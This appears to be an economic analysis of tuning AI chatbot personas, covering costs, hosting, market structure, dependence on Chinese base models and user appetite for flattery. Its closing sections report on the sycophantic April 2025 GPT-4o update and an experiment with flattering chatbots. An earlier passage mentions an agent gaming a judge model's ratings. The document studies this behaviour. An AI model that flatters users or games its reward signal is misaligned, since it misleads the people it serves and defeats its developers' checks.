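- Half of the 8 million tokens are reflections and half are conversations. At each turn of a conversation, the student re-reads everything before it.
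- The student doesn't reason before answering, and each training set goes through the model once.

| Step | Million tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher reads requests and constitution | 3.3 | $0.84 | $2.77 |
| Teacher writes reasoning and preferred answers | 9 | $2.11 | $18.99 |
| Student writes rejected answers | 3 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| DPO, including the reference model | 12 | $0.44 | $5.28 |
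| Student reads prompts and earlier turns | 33.3 | $0.195 | $6.49 |
| Student writes reflections and conversations | 8 | $0.60 | $4.80 |
| Training on those texts | 8 | $0.44 | $3.52 |
| **Total** | | | **$43.65** |

The DPO row counts its 6 million tokens twice because DPO also needs the original model's probability for every answer. Thinking Machines Lab charges the training price for that calculation when a training program requests it, even though it doesn't change any weights. Generating the 6,000 requests would add a dollar or two.

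The teacher accounts for half of the total, and training for only $8.80. Using Thinking Machines Lab's own model, Inkling 2 Small, as the teacher lowers the total to about $32. Even if every text were twice as long, the total would stay below $90. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human comparisons at $500,000, more than ten thousand times the original total, although such a contract covers an assistant's general quality and not just one persona.

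Most of that saving comes from replacing human labels. The price of rented computing has both risen and fallen. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that in July Tinker raised its price for training Qwen3-8B from $0.40 to $0.44 and its price for generating text with the model from $0.40 to $0.60, citing the cost of computing. By November it had cut the price of generating text with the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B from $1.995 to $0.807, but Qwen3-8B's prices were still at their July levels.

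An operator can pay less by doing more of the work. Huynh, who writes for the GPU-rental company Beam and so has an interest in the comparison, estimates that an A100 rented at $1.30 an hour can train an 8-billion-weight model on 14 million tokens per hour, which works out at $0.09 per million tokens. That rate would cut the $8.80 to under $2 if the operator already has working code. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* offers a free notebook on Kaggle, a data-science site, that tunes a 26-billion-weight model on two older GPUs by storing most of the frozen weights in four bits each. Tinker also gives new users $150 of credit, enough to cover the whole $44 bill three times.

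### Failed attempts and labour

Few people get a persona right on the first attempt. In *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a developer called bledden reports using 47 training runs to produce five personas with a three-phase variant of the method. That is about three attempts per persona if each run covered one phase, or about nine if every run covered all three. At $44 an attempt, the computing for each persona would cost between $140 and $410, or less if the developer reused data.

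Labour costs more than the run itself. Someone has to write the constitution and sample requests, get the code working, read the output and decide what to change. Twenty hours of this work at an assumed $50 an hour comes to $1,000, more than twenty times the cost of one run.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that uses 17 billion of its 594 billion weights for each token. In a demonstration for the release, the model tuned another model, Qwen3.5-4B, without a person running the steps, as described in a Chinese technology report, 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026).

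Inkling 2 Small had up to 12 hours and $500 to spend on Tinker to train Qwen3.5-4B to forecast time series such as the weather and Wikipedia page views. It wrote an evaluation and prepared training examples, then found that eight forecasts meant to vary all used the same random seed, and fixed the mistake. Next it compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the forecasts overconfident and less accurate, so Inkling added more recent data and continued with supervised fine-tuning. It finished in 4 hours 17 minutes and spent $426. On held-out data from August and September, the tuned model's error was about 15% lower than the original's.

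The demonstration shows that an agent can manage a tuning project from start to finish and recover from a bad choice along the way. Other open models seem similarly skilled. On PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents tune other models, Inkling 2 Small scored 31.9% and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 36.8%.

The forecasting result is weaker evidence about personas. The agent could measure every forecasting attempt against a correct answer and discard the ones that made things worse, but a persona has no correct answer. An agent could use a judge model to rate whether a reply sounds caring, though it might then optimise for whatever the judge model rates as caring, and the operator would still have to check the result.

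### Testing, hosting and upkeep

Automated tests are cheap. Maiya and colleagues ranked traits using 25,000 judged answers. At the prices above, that would cost about $30, assuming 400 tokens per answer and 200 per judgement. The operator would have to repeat the test for every version.

Loss, the standard measure of training progress, can't replace such tests. deburky's *inkling-small-claude-code* describes an adapter whose loss more than halved on examples held back from training, but which still didn't beat the base model on behaviour.

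Testing by people costs much more. Spending ten minutes on each of 500 conversations takes about 83 hours, which costs about $1,700 at an assumed $20 an hour. That is a modest test for a companion persona, whose problems may appear only after weeks of use. Cheaper training may even raise the total, because developers end up with more versions to test.

Hosting is a continuing expense. Huynh notes that Tinker prices text generation for evaluation rather than for large numbers of users, so operators usually export the adapter and run it elsewhere. Renting one A100 continuously at $1.30 an hour costs about $940 a month, over twenty times the cost of training the persona. Some hosts charge only while a model is working, which suits a persona with few users. Storing the adapter on Tinker costs almost nothing, at $0.10 per gigabyte per month.

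Base models also go out of service. Thinking Machines Lab retired 19 models from Tinker on 12 June 2026, including Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models used in the character-training experiments. An operator who has exported an adapter can keep using it with a copy of the open weights, but can't move it to a newer model with different weights.

Moving the persona to a new model takes another training run. The operator can reuse the constitution, the requests and the teacher's answers, so the computing costs about $22 instead of $44. The tests are harder to reuse because a new base model may express the same persona differently and make different mistakes. An operator who changes models twice a year would spend about $44 a year on retraining and about $3,400 on checking the results with the 500-conversation test above.

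### Users and liability

After tuning a persona, a developer still has to attract users. If advertising costs an assumed $2 per user, the first 10,000 users cost $20,000, about 450 times the computing bill. Word of mouth or a well-known character may bring users for less, but neither depends on the price of training.

Liability can cost even more. A persona that gives a vulnerable person dangerous advice may lead to a lawsuit, whether its training cost $44 or $500,000. An operator may need legal advice, moderation, insurance and a way to keep children out. These expenses depend on who uses the persona and for what, so a small developer can face the same ones as a large company.

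### A long prompt or a tuned model?

A prompted persona needs no training, but the model has to process the prompt again for every reply. A tuned persona saves that expense after an initial outlay. If tuning costs $C$, the prompt has $P$ tokens and the host charges $p$ for each token the model reads, tuning pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{P \times p}$$

replies. Many hosts keep the results of processing a prompt and reuse them, which is called caching. Tinker then charges 80% less, or $0.039 per million tokens on Qwen3-8B. The table uses Tinker's prices and the $44 bill, and assumes that the prompted and tuned models cost the same to host.

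| Length of persona prompt | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 450,000 replies | 2.3 million replies |
| 2,000 tokens | 110,000 replies | 560,000 replies |
| 10,000 tokens | 23,000 replies | 110,000 replies |

An app with 1,000 daily users who each receive 30 replies a day would break even on tuning in 19 days, compared with using a cached prompt of 2,000 tokens. If tuning takes $1,000 more labour than writing a prompt, the app would need 13.4 million replies to break even, which would take nearly 15 months. The operator may want a newer base model before then.

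A larger model breaks even after a similar number of replies. Qwen3.5-397B, which has about fifty times as many weights as the small model, would cost about $291 to tune with the same data. But its host also charges more to read the prompt, so break-even for a cached 2,000-token prompt is about 440,000 replies, compared with 560,000 for the small model.

Hosting affects cost more than model size does. Suppose the prompted persona runs on a shared service that charges by the token, while the tuned one needs its own GPU at $940 a month. A reply with a 2,000-token prompt, 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation (both cached) and 150 tokens of new text costs about $0.00025 on the shared service. The GPU would be cheaper only above roughly 3.8 million replies a month. The example app produces 900,000, so the prompted persona would remain cheaper however long the app ran.

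Tuning therefore saves money only when the prompt it replaces is long, use is heavy, and the host can run many adapters on one copy of the base model. An operator with fewer users needs another reason to tune, such as wanting a persona that persists when users challenge it.

### Does cheaper tuning lead to more variety?

Steven Salop's 1979 model is a standard way for economists to analyze how many versions of a product a market can support. It places customers evenly around a circle according to their tastes, with $n$ competing products spaced equally around it. For personas, each point on the circle could stand for a preferred mix of warmth and bluntness. A customer pays a product's price and also incurs a penalty of $t$ times the distance between the product and their ideal, so a large $t$ means strong tastes.

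Lecture notes from AUEB, the Athens University of Economics and Business, begin the derivation with a customer who has no preference between two neighbouring products. If one costs $p$ and the other $p'$, that customer is at a distance $x$ from the first, where

$$p + tx = p' + t\left(\frac{1}{n} - x\right)$$

Everyone closer to the first product buys it. It draws customers from both sides, so its share of the market is $2x$. With $L$ customers, a cost of $c$ to serve each one and a fixed cost $F$ to enter the market, its profit is

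$$\Pi = L\,(p - c)\,\frac{p' - p + t/n}{t} - F$$

A higher price earns more from each customer but loses some of them to the neighbours. When every firm has found its most profitable price, they all charge $c + t/n$, and each makes a profit of $Lt/n^2 - F$. New firms enter until that profit reaches zero, which happens at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{L\,t}{F}}$$

If there are 100,000 customers, $t$ is $10 and entry costs $10,000, the market supports 10 personas, each with 10,000 users who pay $1 more than it costs to serve them. If entry falls to $100, the market supports 100 personas, each with 1,000 users and a margin of $0.10 per user. A hundredfold fall in fixed cost produces only ten times as many personas, because each new entrant divides the market further and lowers prices.

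In practice, $F$ covers everything a persona needs before it can earn money, including testing, legal advice and a launch campaign. The table shows what happens when tuning becomes a hundred times cheaper but the rest of the $10,000 stays the same.

| Tuning's share of the original fixed cost | New fixed cost | Personas, up from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | 100 |
| 90% | $1,090 | 30 |
| 50% | $5,050 | 14 |
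| 10% | $9,010 | 10 or 11 |

When distribution makes up most of the fixed cost, even free tuning would add almost no new personas. The figures earlier in this section suggest that many operators have already reached that point. Suppose a developer spends $20,000 on finding users and would once have needed a $500,000 contract for human labels. Replacing the contract with a $44 training run cuts the fixed cost from $520,000 to about $20,000, enough for the market to support five times as many personas. Cutting the $44 to $0.44 would then raise the number by only about 0.1%.

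The model also uses the same serving cost per user regardless of the number of users. Hosting a persona with 1,000 users on its own GPU, at $940 a month, would cost $0.94 per user per month, so the smallest variants need shared hosting to be financially viable.

More variety isn't necessarily better for customers as a group. According to *Salop (1979)*, a set of study notes, free entry produces twice as many products as would be best for everyone together. A new firm counts all its customers as a gain, but most of them were already using a similar product, and a slightly better match may not justify another fixed cost. In the example with entry at $10,000, free entry produces ten personas, but five would be best. This calculation measures people's welfare by how well products match their tastes, so a flattering persona counts as a good match for anyone who likes flattery.

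Salop's model assumes that each product comes from a separate firm, which may be its least realistic assumption here. A platform that already has an audience doesn't have to find new users for each persona it adds. The extra cost of each persona may be little more than tuning and testing, and a careless platform can skip much of the testing. Cheap tuning is therefore likely to add more variety through existing platforms than through new companies.

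## Who sells fine-tuning, and who earns the profit?

Alibaba paid to pretrain Qwen3-8B but gives away the weights, so it receives none of the $44 in the previous section. All of that money goes to Thinking Machines Lab, which spends part of it on computing. Fine-tuning services and hosts together now take in more than $2 billion a year, but investors value some of the firms that own the finished assistants more highly. These companies are private and don't publish their profits, so the evidence on who earns the profit comes from revenue, margins and valuations.

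### Who pays whom

The modifier is the firm that retunes a model someone else developed, and the deployer is the firm that offers an assistant to users. The same firm often does both.

| Link in the chain | Examples | Who pays it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Cloud companies, for GPUs |
| Developer of an open-weight base model | Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Usually no one |
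| Developer of a closed base model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Deployers, for each token |
| Fine-tuning service | Tinker, Microsoft Foundry | Modifiers, for training |
| Host | Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten | Deployers, for each token or for reserved GPUs |
| Deployer | Cursor, Airbnb, DoorDash | Users, through subscriptions or purchases |

Many firms cover several links in the supply chain. Fireworks AI both tunes and hosts models, mostly on GPUs that it leases from others. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), Fireworks must pay for the capacity it has committed to whether or not customers use it.

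### OpenAI stops selling tuning

OpenAI used to let any customer tune some of its closed models on their own examples. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can no longer start new training jobs.

Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after training ends. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six on the same page for generally available models. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer. For everyone else, a persona tuned on GPT-4.1 will stop working, and the customer will have the training data but no weights to run elsewhere.

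OpenAI explained the decision in an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said fewer customers needed tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and because prompting had become cheaper and faster. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one developer suspected that a shortage of GPUs was the reason. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that, but tuned models do require it to keep old base models running.

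Microsoft sells tuning of the same models through its cloud service, Foundry, and has kept it going longer than OpenAI. In February, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) told existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that they could tune GPT-4o until at least the end of September and run the tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. The post reports hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens for tuned versions of the two models. That is a small number of customers for Microsoft, which fits OpenAI's account of weak demand, but they used their models heavily.

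### Thinking Machines builds a business on it

Thinking Machines Lab drew the opposite conclusion from the same small market, arguing that few firms customised models because no training platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. Its training service, Tinker, started in October 2025 with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. The company's post *Tinker*, dated 12 December, announced that the service was open to everyone and now included Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. By the service's first anniversary, the company had added more than 20 models, including some from Nvidia, DeepSeek and OpenAI as well as its own Inkling. The smallest model on offer had 4 billion parameters.

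The first customers were researchers who knew how to train models and didn't want to manage GPUs. Businesses followed, with projects in financial analysis, hardware design and coding. According to Thinking Machines Lab, some of the tuned models beat the leading general models at the customer's task.

Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, confirms in its profile *Thinking Machines* that customers can download what they train. The base models are also open, so customers can run the result on another host. On 6 November, 智东西 reported that downloads of tuned versions of Thinking Machines' newest model, Inkling 2 Small, would begin when the base weights came out, which the company planned for the following week.

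Thinking Machines Lab limits what it can earn from customers by letting them leave. Free base models may attract developers to Tinker, but Sacra points out that downloaded weights bring in no hosting revenue. The lab reports that business customers have pushed it towards speed, security and running finished models, so it is moving into hosting.

The business has still grown quickly. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* cites a report in The Information that put annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) at a few hundred million dollars or more in September 2026. At $300 million, a $40 billion valuation would be 133 times revenue. Investors paying that price expect a far larger market than the one OpenAI is leaving.

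### Clouds, specialist hosts and acquisitions

The large cloud providers sell fine-tuning alongside their other services. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal from fine-tuning, Google still offered it for Gemini and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft offers DPO, so businesses that already use its cloud can buy preference tuning there.

Two specialist hosts have reached about $1 billion in annualized revenue. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates that Together AI reached that level in February 2026, up from $618 million at the end of 2025. Fireworks AI's *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reported in July that the company had passed the same mark and was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. If all its revenue came from processing tokens, it would earn about 7 cents per million tokens. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct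 cost of the service, at about 50%. Subscription software companies typically keep more than 70%, and Sacra attributes the difference to GPU costs.

Investors have sharply raised their valuations of hosts during 2026. Baseten's could more than double in five months, as Dina reported in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (2026). Investors have also bid up Cognition, a deployer that makes a coding agent, according to Dina's *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (2026). SpaceX plans to acquire Cognition's rival Cursor for $60 billion, according to a news story excerpted on Slashdot. Together raised $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026).

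| Firm | Main role | Latest agreed valuation | Valuation in later talks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Host | $8.3 billion, July 2026 | | SiliconANGLE |
| Baseten | Host | $13 billion, June 2026 | Up to $30 billion | Dina |
| Modal Labs | Host | $15.75 billion, October 2026 | | Nexithon Technologies |
| Fireworks AI | Host and tuning service | $17.5 billion, July 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | Nexithon Technologies |
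| Thinking Machines Lab | Tuning service and model developer | $12 billion, July 2025 | $40 billion | 智东西 |
| Cognition | Deployer | $48 billion, September 2026 | $70 billion to $80 billion | Dina |
| Cursor | Deployer | $60 billion, sale to SpaceX | | Slashdot |

Several smaller tuning services are no longer independent companies. The data company Databricks bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion in 2023. In 2025 Rubrik, a data-security firm, bought Predibase, and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, bought OpenPipe. All three buyers already had business customers and could add tuning to what they sold them, which makes it hard for a small firm that sells only tuning to compete.

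### What became of human labels

Large developers still spend heavily on human data, although someone building a persona no longer needs it. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies. US firms also sell labelled training data to Chinese AI laboratories, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two congressional committee chairs want closer scrutiny of those sales.

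Much of the work can now be done without people comparing answers, as Inkling 2 Small shows. In its main reinforcement learning run, hidden tests and automatic checks were used to score code, and written scoring rules and judge models were used to score documents and tool use. To improve the model's conduct, Thinking Machines Lab gave a teacher model a prompt describing good behaviour and trained Inkling 2 Small to match the teacher. Dhoot and colleagues used a similar method for their cautious persona.

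People still have to decide what counts as a good result, and data companies can sell that work. Proximal, a US data start-up, built a task for Thinking Machines Lab, the forecasting exercise in which Inkling 2 Small tuned another model. A well-designed task can score any number of attempts, whereas a human comparison covers one pair of answers. This is only one contract, and there are no good public figures for the price or volume of comparisons sold in 2026, so it's unclear how far the market has shifted from comparisons to tasks.

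### One base model, many adapters

Hosts have an advantage over people who run their own machines because one copy of a base model can serve many LoRA adapters. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes how Tinker also uses LoRA to run several customers' training jobs on the same machines.

Much of the saving comes from pooling demand. Suppose a persona has $m$ requests in progress on average, arriving at random. The number in progress then varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m}$, so a host that wants a safety margin of three standard deviations needs room for $m + 3\sqrt{m}$ requests. If $n$ such personas share one pool, the host needs room for

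$$nm + 3\sqrt{nm}$$

The safety margin grows more slowly than the demand. The table assumes that each persona averages one request at a time.

| Personas | Capacity with separate machines | Capacity with a shared pool | Average use of the shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 100 | 400 | 130 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,300 | 97% |

A host with 100 personas needs about a third of the capacity that 100 separate operators would need. Growing from 100 personas to 10,000 cuts the capacity per persona by only another fifth, from 1.3 to 1.03. On these numbers, pooling gives any host a large advantage over a lone operator, but gives the largest host only a modest advantage over a medium-sized one.

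Sharing GPUs among personas doesn't fully even out demand, because many users are online in the same evening hours. Personas can also share a GPU only if they use the same base model. A host therefore has a reason to concentrate on a few popular base models, and an operator who tunes an obscure one may have to pay for a whole GPU.

Downloadable adapters limit what a host can charge. If the host raises its price, the operator can move the adapter to any other host that runs the same base model. However, Nexithon Technologies argues that Fireworks customers are tied to the company because a tuned model is hard to move once it is in production.

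DoorDash's experience partly supports both positions. The company told congressional investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. Moving a model to a new host is easier than replacing it, because its behaviour stays the same. The difficulty of switching probably comes more from the systems built around a model than from the tuned weights.

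### Does better prompting make tuning unnecessary?

Others share OpenAI's view that most customers can do without tuning. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, accepts that tuning works but considers it too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, says a few firms such as Cursor and Cognition train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers quotes both in an article for Tessl, which sells such tools.

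Companies that sell tuning publish their own figures on its use and benefits. Fireworks reported that more than 95% of the tokens it processes come from models specialised on customers' data. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) includes an example about summarising medical papers, with a table in which tuning raises accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95%, shortens prompts from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400, and cuts running costs by 30% to 50%. Microsoft doesn't describe the tests behind these ranges.

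Fireworks' figure is compatible with Voss's account, because it measures tokens rather than customers. If one customer in 20 used a tuned model and sent 400 times as many tokens as each of the others, tuned models would handle 95% of the traffic. Sacra thinks Fireworks' revenue is probably concentrated among a few large customers. Firms that have tuned an open model also have a particular reason to choose a host like Fireworks, so its traffic is weak evidence of how common tuning is elsewhere.

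The evidence therefore supports tuning for heavy users with a specialised task, and prompting for most others. Almost none of it concerns personas, but the break-even figures in the previous section suggest the same conclusion for them. If most customers do choose prompting, companies that sell only training will suffer most. Companies that host models will still be paid for every reply from a prompted persona, and they can charge for the extra tokens in a longer prompt.

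### Where the profit goes

When one input to a product becomes cheap, its sellers can no longer charge much for it, and the gain goes to whoever controls something that others can't easily replace. Suppose users pay $20 a month for an assistant, and the deployer spends $5 per user on tuning and $5 on hosting, leaving a margin of $10. If tuning becomes free, the deployer could keep the extra $5. But if many rivals can offer an equally good assistant, competition will push the price towards $15, and users will get the saving. If GPUs are scarce, hosts can raise their prices and take it instead.

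Computing was scarce in 2026, and Tinker raised some prices in July because of the shortage. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) had agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines Lab, Fireworks and Together, which all depend on its hardware. It might also supply about half of a new $5 billion to $6 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). Because some of the money behind these valuations comes from the companies' own supplier, the valuations are weaker evidence of what other investors expect.

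Access to users is also scarce. SpaceX offered $60 billion for Cursor, even though Cursor had built its flagship model on someone else's open weights. The offer is more than twice the combined July valuations of Fireworks and Together, two suppliers that help run Cursor's product. The gap had narrowed by autumn, when Fireworks alone was seeking a valuation of up to $40 billion.

These figures fit the idea that profit moves away from tuning, but they don't show whether hosts or deployers will keep more of it. Hosts are in a strong position partly because GPUs are scarce. Nexithon Technologies cites a conservative forecast that used H100s will sell for 11% to 19% of their original list price by 2027. If so, new rivals could enter cheaply while existing hosts were still paying for capacity leased at higher prices. A deployer with loyal users would be less exposed to a fall in GPU prices.

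### Dependence on Chinese base models

Much of this chain depends on base models from China. According to longform.social, USCC's *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Chinese laboratories also produced seven of the site's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025. Inkling 2 Small's score of 31 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis would make it the best open-weight model from outside China, but the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

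On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of this dependence. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want the government to support American open-weight models. The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as examples they called "illustrative, not exhaustive" (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

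Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Its chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures understate how widely firms use these models, as the House committees pointed out.

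Buyers further along the chain may not know which model they are using. Anysphere sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public did not learn that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi until an independent developer discovered this. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that they also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. That would make a persona's base model a commercial concern for anyone hoping to sell to the government.

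A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does next, so users depend on the developer mainly for future versions. The chairs wrote that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also wrote that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and are supported by state investors and subsidised computing. The documents and briefings from the three companies are good evidence of how those firms use the models, but the chairs' claim that Beijing is deliberately creating dependence is harder to verify.

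Free base models may not last even without such a plan. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese developers were trying various ways to earn money from open weights, with uncertain prospects. If they began charging for new versions, or stopped releasing them, good base models would become scarce again and their developers could claim a share of what hosts and deployers now keep. American substitutes also depend partly on Chinese models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained the first Inkling partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5. The lab also used output from Kimi K3 for Inkling 2 Small.

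A small persona business is less exposed than DoorDash is with its embedded model, because it can cheaply retrain a persona on another base model. The main expense of switching is testing the result.

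## Do users reward flattery, and do companion apps profit from it?

A firm that can retrain a persona for a few dozen dollars can adjust it to whatever its users reward. If they reward agreement, competition could spread flattery, because developers of frank assistants would have to copy their agreeable rivals or lose users to them. Cheap tuning increases this risk because any small firm can now build a sycophantic persona like the one Maiya and colleagues trained.

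People tend to prefer a supportive chatbot to a neutral or disapproving one, but on average they don't want an ordinary assistant to flatter them more than it already does. Companion apps may be an exception, because they attract people who want conversation for its own sake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

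The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main training signal but three points higher on users' ratings. Training then favours flattery if the ratings carry more than a third of the main signal's weight, even if nobody intended to build a flattering model.

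OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The few users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

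The episode shows that users' ratings can push a model towards flattery even when its developer discourages it, and that a company may reverse course when the flattery becomes obvious. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and staff watching the results, which a small modifier may not have.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat reported that they valued GPT-4o's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness. Some had treated it as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon later argued that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

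OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so these users were defending a version that the company considered more balanced. OpenAI (2026) also cited a practical reason when it announced the final retirement, saying that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still use it through the company's paid interface, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates demand, because it seems to count all users, although only paying users could select the model. The people who fought for GPT-4o were still a small minority, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions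 of users, so a minority of that size could support a business.

### An experiment with 30 decisions

The largest experiment on flattery and decision-making found less harm than most researchers expected. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. In one, participants divided $3 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they split money between savings and a stock fund, estimated a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The economists took all the tasks from other researchers' earlier work, so they couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result.

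For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then went through one of three conditions, chosen at random:

- In the control condition, they made their final choice without any chat.
- In the baseline condition, they first discussed the decision for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT.
- In the more sycophantic condition, the chatbot had the same instructions, plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

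Half of the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used GPT-4o. Every participant went through all three conditions, with three or four decisions in each.

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that could come up across the 30 tasks and had a second model check which ones the chatbot raised. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Human raters who checked a sample of the conversations broadly agreed with the second model's findings.

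To see whether the flattery pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the economists compared participants who leaned towards a higher answer, such as giving the stranger more money, with those who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's choices vary.) The baseline chat lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap changed by

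$$-0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

The sycophantic chatbot had therefore closed about a fifth of the gap.

| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even marginal evidence of a wider gap was one in which people stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the outcome, and about 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

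With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no chat at all. The added agreement had cancelled the benefit of the conversation, but it hadn't made choices more extreme than they would have been without AI.

### Why flattering advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information the chatbot gave people along with the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, participants made smaller errors after a baseline chat than without one. The two groups also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. Longer chats had no such effect, which suggests extra time to think wasn't the cause.

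People may also discount praise they expect. Someone who knows that a friend likes everything will hear "it's fine" as criticism. Similarly, a person used to ChatGPT may learn something from a mildly supportive answer and ignore the usual encouragement. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot did worse, since it flattered more than people were used to. It also fits the finding that participants who used AI at least weekly benefited more from the baseline chat than those who used it less often. The economists acknowledge that the evidence for these mechanisms is mostly correlational.

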